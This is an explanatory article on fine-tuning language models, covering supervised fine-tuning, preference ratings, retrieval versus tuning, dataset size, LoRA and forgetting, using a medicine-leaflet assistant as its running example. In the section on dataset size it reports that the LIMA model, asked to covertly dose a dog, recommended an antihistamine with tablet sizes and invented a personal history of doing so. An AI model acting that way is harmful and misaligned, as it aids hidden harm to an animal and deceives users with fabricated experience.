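# Fine-tuning language models on example answers, summaries and ratings

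## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained language model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then on a much smaller set of texts they chose for a purpose, such as answering customers' questions. This second phase produces chat assistants. It now usually has several stages that use different kinds of data, and the whole phase is called post-training.

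A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. After pretraining, the weights stay fixed unless someone fine-tunes the model, as *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) explains. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. It continues text and hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions.

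A base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). This is quite a good prediction, since a question in a textbook or quiz often has another question after it. Lambert also shows how two real models continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, produced the right name, then added dated news items and a note about which weekday 2009 began on. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that untuned models repeat the question, invent further questions, add loosely related context, or answer in a form that people find unhelpful. The same paper found that base models gave better answers without any training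 when the prompt included a few worked examples, so a good part of the ability to answer is present before fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most basic kind, trains the same weights as pretraining, still to predict the next token. Developers replace the web pages with example conversations, insert special tokens where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, and usually count only the answer's tokens in the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. Post-training as a whole is also shorter than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days and everything after it took about 9 days, including repeat runs to find good settings.

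Researchers disagree about how much such a short phase of training can add. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects a format and style. They had got a good assistant by tuning a model on only 1,000 careful examples. Lambert thinks they drew the wrong lesson. He argues that a few thousand examples do change a model's manner and raise its scores on chat tests, but that the gains often fail to carry over to harder skills, while base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. He thinks post-training draws out unused ability in the base model. In one of his examples, the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid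 only the post-training. He concedes that this view may fit post-training that uses little compute better than the compute-heavy training used for frontier models.

Pretraining and fine-tuning are also less distinct than they used to be. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in "midtraining", a 100-billion-token stage that comes before the base model is finished. A recent base model may therefore have seen many questions followed by answers, and the France example probably describes older base models better.

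Before large models arrived, the best results in question answering or summarisation came from fine-tuning a model on a dataset for that one task. Lambert traces the move away from this to the idea of treating every task as text in and text out, which Google's T5 made prominent. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, then trained single models on large collections of tasks phrased as instructions, and the models could follow instructions for tasks outside the collection. This was instruction tuning, which *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines as adapting a model's parameters so that it responds to queries with relevant, helpful answers. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT added people's judgements to the training. After SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, its developers trained a reward model (a second model that predicts how people would rate a response) and then trained the assistant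 to score well with it. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same method but collected the data slightly differently.

### One question, three training signals

Suppose a developer wants a model that helps people with medicine leaflets. A user pastes in the leaflet for a twice-daily tablet and asks, "I forgot this morning's tablet. Should I take two tonight?" The leaflet contains the sentence "Do not take a double dose to make up for a forgotten one" below the storage advice and a warning for people with kidney disease.

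The developer could ask a pharmacist to write an example answer, called a *demonstration*: "No. Take your usual one tablet tonight and leave out the one you missed." SFT then raises the probability of those words after that question. A demonstration specifies the whole answer, including its length, its tone and the decision to open with "No", and it can supply an answer that the model would never have produced. But SFT gives "No" the same weight as "usual", although getting "No" wrong would double the dose. It also gives no credit to an equally good answer in different words, and it shows the model no examples of answers to avoid. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness that SFT shares with other learning by imitation: the model practises only on the expert's text, so once its own output strays from that text,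 one error can lead to the next. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

A *reference summary* would be the same pharmacist's five-sentence version of the whole leaflet. It works as a training target in the same way a demonstration does, and it shows which parts of the two-thousand-word leaflet a patient needs. Developers can also leave it out of training and compare the model's summaries with it. But it records only one person's selection. If the pharmacist left out the kidney warning and the model included it, the model's summary might be better even though it matched the reference less closely. A reference summary also doesn't test whether the leaflet is correct, and a faithful summary of an out-of-date leaflet repeats its errors.

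For *ratings*, the model can write the candidate answers, and a person picks the one they prefer. One answer reads "No, just one tablet. The leaflet says not to double up." The other opens with sympathy, explains how the level of a drug falls over a day, and gives the same advice in its third paragraph. People can often choose the better of two answers when they could not have written either, and they can judge by qualities that are hard to put into an instruction, such as warmth. Lambert adds that this kind of training works on the whole response, whereas SFT works token by token. He also notes that it shows the model which responses to avoid.

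By contrast, the label on a pair records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. If a rater chose an answer for its sympathy and it was also the longer one, training may pick up either trait. If both answers had wrongly recommended two tablets, a forced choice would have rewarded the better-written one, whereas a score or a thumbs down could have marked both as bad. A rater who does not check the leaflet can only reward the answer that sounds right.

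### The usual order of the stages

Most developers now run pretraining, then SFT, then preference training, and then often reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Preference training means any training on ratings, whether through a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or directly on the rated pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). In the leaflet case, a program could check whether an answer gives the right number of tablets for fourteen days, but it could not easily check whether the answer would calm a worried person, which is a reason to keep training on people's ratings.

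SFT comes first because later stages learn from the model's own attempts, and a base model that answers a question with more questions produces little worth comparing. Developers choose the order of the later stages partly by trial. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than straight after SFT. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in a different order, with a large round of reinforcement learning, then a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, then more reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train specialist models after a shared SFT stage and then merge their skills into a single model.

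Commercial laboratories rarely publish the intermediate steps, so evidence about single stages comes largely from open projects that release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Tülu 3, also from the Allen Institute, starts from Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes three stages, each with its own type of data: prompts with completions, preferences, and rewards that a program can verify. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate downloads of Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B*, the company's 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 went through pretraining on 11.2 trillion tokens, midtraining on reasoning text, SFT, and a form of preference training. A mirrored copy of the model's release page, *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, lists saved models from each post-training step.

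Ettinger and colleagues scored Olmo 3 Think 32B after every stage. The last column of this selection shows Olmo 3.1, which they trained with reinforcement learning for about three times as long.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
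| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Mathematics scores improve at every stage. The chat score rises sharply with preference training, then falls back to exactly its level after SFT, and factual recall ends below its starting point. These changes are unlikely to be noise, since repeat runs of the chat test differ by a little over one point and those of PopQA by much less. A developer who looked only at the final model would see strong reasoning but miss that the model had gained some chat quality and factual recall during training and then lost them.

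Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so the results after a stage don't show that stage's effect alone. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point and addresses the problem by training the same models along five different paths, including SFT alone, SFT then DPO, and two paths that swap the order of DPO and reinforcement learning. Most comparisons of public checkpoints have no such control. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on recalling information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, then only to 49 and 48 after the two later stages. SFT appears to have made most of the difference, but because it came first, its gains may be ones that any training on conversations would have brought.

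### Helpfulness, honesty and accuracy

Developers hope fine-tuning will make a model both more helpful and more honest, but test scores often don't separate these qualities from accuracy. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user needs, as judged by people or measured by a task test. Accuracy is agreement with the facts. Honesty is whether the model gives the answer its own knowledge supports and admits uncertainty where it has any.

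Helpfulness, honesty and accuracy are different properties of a reply. Suppose a user pastes in a medicine's leaflet and asks what to do about a forgotten tablet. A reply that repeats the entire dosage section is accurate but not very helpful, because the user still has to find the one sentence that matters. If the user has no leaflet to paste, and the model learned its advice from an old edition that the manufacturer has since corrected, a reply that gives the old advice and says it is from memory is honest but inaccurate. If the model's probabilities are split almost evenly between one tablet and two, and the right answer is one, a reply that gives one as certain is accurate but expresses false certainty. A test that only compares answers with the facts would not detect this.

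To measure a model's honesty, researchers therefore need evidence, apart from its answers, of what information it has. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated true from false statements, some containing "not", perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training repaired their answers. The probes also did well at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but on this task post-training made the models' answers worse, on average, at separating the two.

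A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model knows it in the sense that honesty requires, and a base model that fails to use the information is hardly lying. Still, the gap between the information a probe finds and the model's answers can be measured, and fine-tuning can widen or narrow it. Laubrock also ran an experiment that added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to mistake the human messages for the AI's and the AI's for human.

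## Choosing the question-answer pairs

Before writing any pairs, a developer has to decide whether to fine-tune at all, because two cheaper methods don't change the model's weights. Prompting puts instructions, and perhaps a few worked examples, before the user's question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also searches a document store for passages to add to the prompt. The system converts the question and every passage into vectors, then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

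### Prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning

The choice between prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval depends mostly on whether the model lacks a format, a skill or a set of facts. Prompting is the natural first try for a format, because a developer can write or change an instruction such as "answer in two sentences and name the part of the leaflet you used" in a minute. A skill such as multi-step arithmetic is harder to put into an instruction, so fine-tuning is more useful there. Developers usually supply missing facts through retrieval.

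*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) explains one such choice, for a chat service about live events. The service's developers kept instructions and tone in the prompt but put the catalogue in a searchable store. Pasting thousands of events into every prompt would have been slow and expensive, and would have made the model worse at finding the right one. Fine-tuning would have meant retraining whenever the catalogue changed, and would have left no separate search step to inspect. Medicine leaflets raise the same problems because manufacturers revise them and somebody may need to check which edition an answer came from.

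The best-known test of the choice is *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023). It tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. It compared retrieval from the relevant Wikipedia articles with training each model on those articles, either unchanged or with ten paraphrases of every passage. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25.

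| Model | Untuned | Untuned, with retrieval | Tuned on articles | Tuned on paraphrases too | Tuned on paraphrases, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval gave much higher accuracy than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning the model first made retrieval work less well. Llama 2 scored below chance after training on the plain articles. Accuracy rose with every added paraphrase, which suggests that a model needs training on several wordings of a new fact before it can use that fact. But the test favored retrieval, because each question came from a single passage in the store. The models were also trained on raw text, so the result doesn't show how well question-answer pairs would have worked.

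In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did train models on question-answer pairs, using events from 2024. Mistral 7B scored 27.6% untuned, 32.0% after training on articles, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after training on pairs. The last score is less impressive than it looks, because many test questions probably closely resembled training questions. Different models wrote the two sets, but both worked from the same short passages. The tuned models also got an extra output layer built for picking one of the options, while the models with retrieval had to predict a letter.

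*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to retrieval. The team had a 70-billion-parameter model write question-answer pairs and rewritten documents about a set of source texts, then trained smaller models on an even mixture of the two. Across two models and three sets of texts, the tuned model beat retrieval in five of six cases. On QuaLITY, a reading test on 265 fictional stories, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.0%, less than two points above retrieval. That took 700 million tokens of training, roughly 400 times the length of the stories. Combining the tuned models with retrieval gave a relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone, the opposite of what Ovadia and colleagues had found.

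So fine-tuning can put new facts into a model, but few developers would do what that requires for documents they could simply search. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) still describes wide agreement that retrieval is better for rare or specialised knowledge. But retrieval can fail too. If the search returns the leaflet for the wrong medicine, the model will quote that leaflet accurately, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out. *FineTuneBench* (2024) also warns that models don't reliably follow a retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

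Availability also matters, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform, and in July it shut out those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. Customers who want to keep tuning will need another provider, or a model with downloadable weights such as Llama or Qwen.

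### What each answer has to show

If the developer decides to tune because the model reads leaflets badly even when given the right one, the training prompts should look like the prompts the finished system will produce. If the system will paste in retrieved passages, including some irrelevant ones, the training prompts should include them too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, RAFT. Each prompt contains a question, the document that answers it and several distractors, and the training answer quotes the right document before drawing its conclusion.

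In one weak pair, the whole prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with these tablets?" and the answer is "Great question! Ibuprofen is a very common painkiller and is usually fine, but always consult your doctor." The user doesn't name the tablets, so the answer teaches the model to reassure people without evidence. It also teaches the model to open with praise and add the same advice to every answer.

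In the corrected version, the prompt includes the leaflet, which says, "If you have kidney disease, ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen." The answer becomes "That depends on your kidneys. The leaflet tells people with kidney disease to ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen with these tablets. If you have kidney disease, or aren't sure, ask first." This gives the reader the deciding condition and its source. The developer should also write a companion pair in which the leaflet doesn't mention ibuprofen and the answer says so, so that the model isn't trained only on leaflets that settle the question.

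Explaining an answer can matter as much as getting it right. When Han and colleagues trained a model on short answers without explanations, its accuracy was poor. When they added a brief explanation to each answer, the model learned more per token from synthetic pairs than from any of the rewritten documents they tried. They suspect that documents supply facts, while pairs teach a model how to recall and apply them. In support of this, pairs about medical documents helped the model learn from the unrelated QuaLITY stories, although pairs about the stories themselves helped more.

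### How many pairs, and how varied

The argument for small datasets rests largely on one experiment. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers to one style. For example, they used only highly rated Stack Exchange answers between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and dropped any written in the first person.

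Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Compared with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, LIMA's answers were judged equal or better in 65% of cases. A LLaMA model of the same size, tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, did worse than LIMA. Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that tuning mostly teaches style.

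They also varied the training data for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions led to higher grades than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways. Enlarging the training set by as much as 16 times did not improve the grades.

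Adding a few examples of a missing type could make a big difference. LIMA's training set had no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when people tried to chat with it. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. The 13 training examples of refusing a harmful request were less effective. When a user complained about a barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, the model's reply recommended an antihistamine, listed the tablet sizes and included a claim of having used it on dogs before. The model had been trained on refusals of openly harmful requests but failed to detect this disguised one, and it invented a personal history despite the filter on first-person answers.

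*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* presented its good results from prompting untuned models as further support for the hypothesis. The main challenge to it came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of a mathematics test right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the test problems, using Zhou and colleagues' instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

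That result casts doubt on LIMA's evidence about quantity. If a judge model can prefer fluent wrong answers so heavily, the flat grades ChatGPT gave may only show that the style had stopped improving. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. Across mathematics, coding and multi-step questions, the score *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, and each further point takes more examples than the last.

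They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best. That seems right about how many examples a skill needs, but less certain about where the skill comes from. A thousand worked solutions may teach a model to reason, or to use reasoning it picked up in pretraining, and a rising score is consistent with either. One of their own results favors Zhou and colleagues' view. They tuned a model on multi-step questions that contained no recent facts, and its accuracy on direct questions about recent news still rose from 8% to 32%. The training can't have supplied the news, so the model must have got better at using what it already knew, or at guessing.

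For a leaflet assistant, a few hundred careful pairs should be enough to set the length and tone of its answers and teach it to quote the leaflet. Teaching it to work out doses across a fortnight may take thousands. A general assistant needs far more, and *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, puts the figure at around a million prompts, after which returns diminish quickly.

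### Who writes the answers, and who checks them

According to the same chapter, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples was considered state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared. Large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks. People can supply information that no available model has, such as how a particular clinic handles repeat prescriptions, but they write examples slowly. Zhou and colleagues said the main limitation of their approach was the effort of writing good examples.

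In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the imitation data did not cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident manner without its accuracy, much as the LIMA copy later did on mathematics. The finding concerns broad imitation by weak base models and doesn't rule out using a stronger model's answers to teach a particular skill.

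A stronger model doesn't always write better training data. When Han and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter writer with a 70-billion-parameter one, the tuned model improved by only 0.1% with question-answer pairs, at 88 million tokens of training data, compared with 4.5% on average with rewritten documents. They also cite a 2025 study in which the 32-billion-parameter QwQ produced better training data for mathematics and code than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues describe a broader shift between 2023 and 2025, away from labels bought through commercial interfaces and towards data from open-weight models.

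One possible reason is how closely the answers match what the model would write itself. SFT gives no credit for a good answer that is worded differently from the example. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a model to copy every token can amplify noise and damage what it learned in pretraining. They describe several ways to choose or change the data instead. GRAPE keeps the answers that the model already considers likely. Rejection sampling has the model write its own answers and keeps the correct ones. Self-distillation has the model rewrite an expert's answer in its own style.

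All of these methods carry a risk that Xie and colleagues identify in a related setting, where training gives less weight to tokens that the model rates as improbable. A low probability can mean that the wording is odd, or that the answer contains something the model hasn't learned. If an untuned model tends to recommend two tablets after a missed dose, a filter for probable answers might discard a pharmacist's correct advice to take one. It is safer to check candidates for correctness first, then choose the one that fits the model best. Facts that are new to the model need separate care, because training on them can make it more likely to guess.

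The way to check an answer depends on what it contains. A program can verify a tablet count, but a pharmacist has to confirm that a reply kept the kidney warning. To build their test, Ovadia and colleagues had GPT-4 write four questions per passage and pick the two most specific, which people then verified. Checkers will disagree about style. In Zhou and colleagues' study, pairs of people agreed about 80% of the time on which of two answers was better, counting a half agreement when only one of them called a tie. It also helps if different people write the training and test prompts. Zhou and colleagues set up two separate groups, but admitted that contact between them had left shared assumptions in the data.

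### Medicine

A comparison can easily overstate the value of tuning, as medical question answering shows. Ovadia and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles about anatomy and ran a standard anatomy test with and without five worked examples in the prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned | Untuned, five examples | Tuned, five examples | Untuned, with retrieval |
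|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.3 | 43.0 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| Orca 2 7B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 63.7 |

The tuned Llama 2 with five examples in the prompt scores ten points higher than the untuned model with none, but the gain is only about three points when both get the same number of examples. The test has only 135 questions, so most of these differences amount to a few answers. The retrieval scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the best of several settings for the number of passages. For Mistral and Llama 2, however, even the worst setting beat tuning when the prompt had no worked examples.

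Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, made the comparison on a larger scale, testing seven medically trained language models against the general models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and allowed for statistical uncertainty. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of cases, worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. Those models are old now, but newer general models have probably been trained on even more medical text, which leaves less for medical tuning to add.

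The gains held up better when the questions were about particular documents. In Han and colleagues' experiments, both tuned models beat retrieval on LongHealth, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about long medical documents. The training text came from those same documents, so the models had learned their contents rather than medicine in general. A developer who did the same with leaflets would have to retrain the model whenever a manufacturer issued a new edition.

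## Training on the pairs without losing other abilities

SFT on a small dataset often takes a few hundred short steps. Each step makes some example answers more probable by changing weights that the model also uses for everything else. A model can therefore get better at medicine leaflets and worse at following instructions in the same run.

### One training step

Suppose a user asks the leaflet assistant whether to take two tablets after missing one, and the example answer is "Take one tonight". The training program joins the question and answer into one sequence, with markers separating the turns. It then flags the question's tokens to exclude them from the loss, but the model still receives them as input. The marker that ends the answer normally stays in the loss so that the model learns where to stop.

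The model reads the whole sequence in one pass and, at each position, gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose each of the answer's three words is a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. This example ignores the end marker. A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The loss is zero if the probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero.

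| Token | Probability | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| one | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.8 |
| tonight | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.2 |

The total loss is 2.53 and the mean is 0.84. The last column shows how strongly the training step acts on each word. The model gives every token a raw score before it computes probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score is that token's probability minus 1. So the step acts four times as strongly on "one", the least expected word, as on "tonight". The training algorithm then traces these slopes back through the network to work out how much each weight contributed, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

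The step also pushes every other token down by the probability the model gave it. Xie and colleagues describe this as training towards a "one-hot" target, which puts all the probability on the demonstrated token. Suppose the model gave 0.4 to "1" and 0.3 to "two" at the second position. "Take 1 tonight" gives the same advice as the example, while "Take two tonight" would double the dose. But the loss at that position is 1.609 however the model divides the remaining probability between them, and the step pushes "1" down harder than "two" because the model gave it more probability. The calculation doesn't take meaning into account, so if the pharmacist had written "two" by mistake, the step would have raised "two" in the same way.

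Some newer methods keep the data and change how much each token counts. DFT, for example, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so "one" would count for 0.2 and "tonight" for 0.8. This reduces the influence of odd wordings, but also of the word that matters most here. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability and little to those with a probability near 0 or 1. For a token with probability *q*, the weight is *q* × (logit(0.93) − logit(*q*)), where logit(*q*) = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and any negative result is replaced with zero. The three words get weights of about 1.29, 0.79 and 0.96. They report higher mathematics scores than SFT or DFT on all three models they trained.

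Weights like these still don't distinguish an odd wording from a new fact, so Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, adds a second model as a teacher. It sets the target for the demonstrated token at its current probability and distributes the rest according to a blend of the model's own predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher gave probability to both "one" and "1", training would preserve both options. The method did better than the alternatives in ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset, but it needs a teacher that is competent in the subject.

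### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each update. The batch size is the number of pairs used for each update, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained models on 2,674 chemistry questions for two epochs. That makes about 334 updates with batches of 16, or about 84 with batches of 64.

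A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high makes each update overshoot and damages abilities unrelated to the new task. Joshi and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 7B at rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. As the rate increased, scores on the new task improved only up to a point, but forgetting kept growing. At the highest rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a free-form answer but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests, so a developer who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the damage.

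A large batch averages out the quirks of single pairs and can steady big updates. But with a fixed number of epochs, it also means fewer updates, so the model may learn too little. Raising the learning rate to compensate can cause the forgetting that the larger batch seemed to prevent. Joshi and colleagues found that, at learning rates below the point where severe forgetting began, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without making the model lose more of its old abilities.

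With too many epochs, the model starts to memorise the wording of individual answers. Severe forgetting began early in runs with a bad learning rate, so stopping sooner doesn't prevent it. At low rates, a third epoch modestly improved results on the chemistry questions and caused little further forgetting. The loss on the new task and the size of the weight changes didn't indicate forgetting, since both looked much the same in runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

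### Training fewer weights with LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the program must keep each weight's slope and running averages in memory along with the weight itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them.

A weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 × 16) and *A* (16 × 4,096), so the model uses *W* + *BA*. The developer chooses the rank, which is 16 here. Training adjusts only the 131,072 weights in *A* and *B*, 1/128 of the number in *W*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Afterwards the developer can add *BA* into *W*, or store it as a small separate file and load it when needed. However, a rank-16 correction can change the matrix's output in only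 16 independent directions.

In early tests, this restriction often protected old abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full tuning on code and mathematics, then scored the models on abilities they had before. After instruction tuning on code, the LoRA model scored 0.509 and the fully tuned one 0.414. After instruction tuning on mathematics, the scores were almost equal, at 0.567 and 0.559. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training.

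LoRA also learned less, so it may have forgotten less simply because it had changed less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. At large learning rates, however, it forgot more than full tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that plain LoRA caused a substantial drop on earlier tasks. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strengths estimated from stand-in data for those tasks, recovered about four points. A heavier penalty preserved more of the earlier performance but slowed learning. LoRA is a reasonable choice when memory is limited, but old abilities still need to be tested.

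### What a tuned model forgets

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tuned models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. One tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates. After tuning, the share of non-food inputs that the models recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and the share of non-English questions they answered in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

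Tuning lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points across these three models and 16 popular mathematics and coding models from Hugging Face. That average fairly represents models people download, but not necessarily the loss that SFT has to cause, since the makers of those models may never have tried to preserve the abilities that Tang and colleagues tested.

It's also unclear how much of this is lost ability. A model that answers every message with a nutrient estimate may still be able to recognise a greeting, but have learned to use one format everywhere. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored forgotten abilities. Joshi and colleagues saw much smaller drops on multiple-choice tests, which also suggests that some of the ability remains, although their two groups of tests covered different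 abilities. Forgotten facts should be discussed separately, with the question of what the model knew before tuning.

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem without further training. They send the question to the tuned model, then show its answer to the original model and ask for a final reply. The original model can use the nutrient estimate while answering in French, or ignore it if the message wasn't about food. On average this kept 92.0% of the gains from tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance, but every question has to go through both models.

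### The case against off-policy data

Two studies from 2025 attributed the forgetting to where the training answers came from. SFT usually trains on answers from a person or another model, which makes it off-policy. Reinforcement learning (RL) is usually on-policy, because the model learns from answers it has just written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and others with GRPO, an RL method that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. When they compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old abilities, RL had improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT had reached similar scores only with a loss of old abilities.

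They attribute the difference to KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's. Suppose the model answers the missed-tablet question with "Take one tonight" 40% of the time, "Just your usual tablet" 10% of the time, and "Take two" 50% of the time. RL that rewards correct advice can eliminate the wrong answer, "Take two", and scale up the other two to 80% and 20%. The divergence is the sum, over the answers, of new probability × ln(new ÷ old), which comes to ln 2, or 0.69. If SFT trained the model always to write "Just your usual tablet", the advice would be equally correct, but the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, RL ends at the correct solution closest to the starting model.

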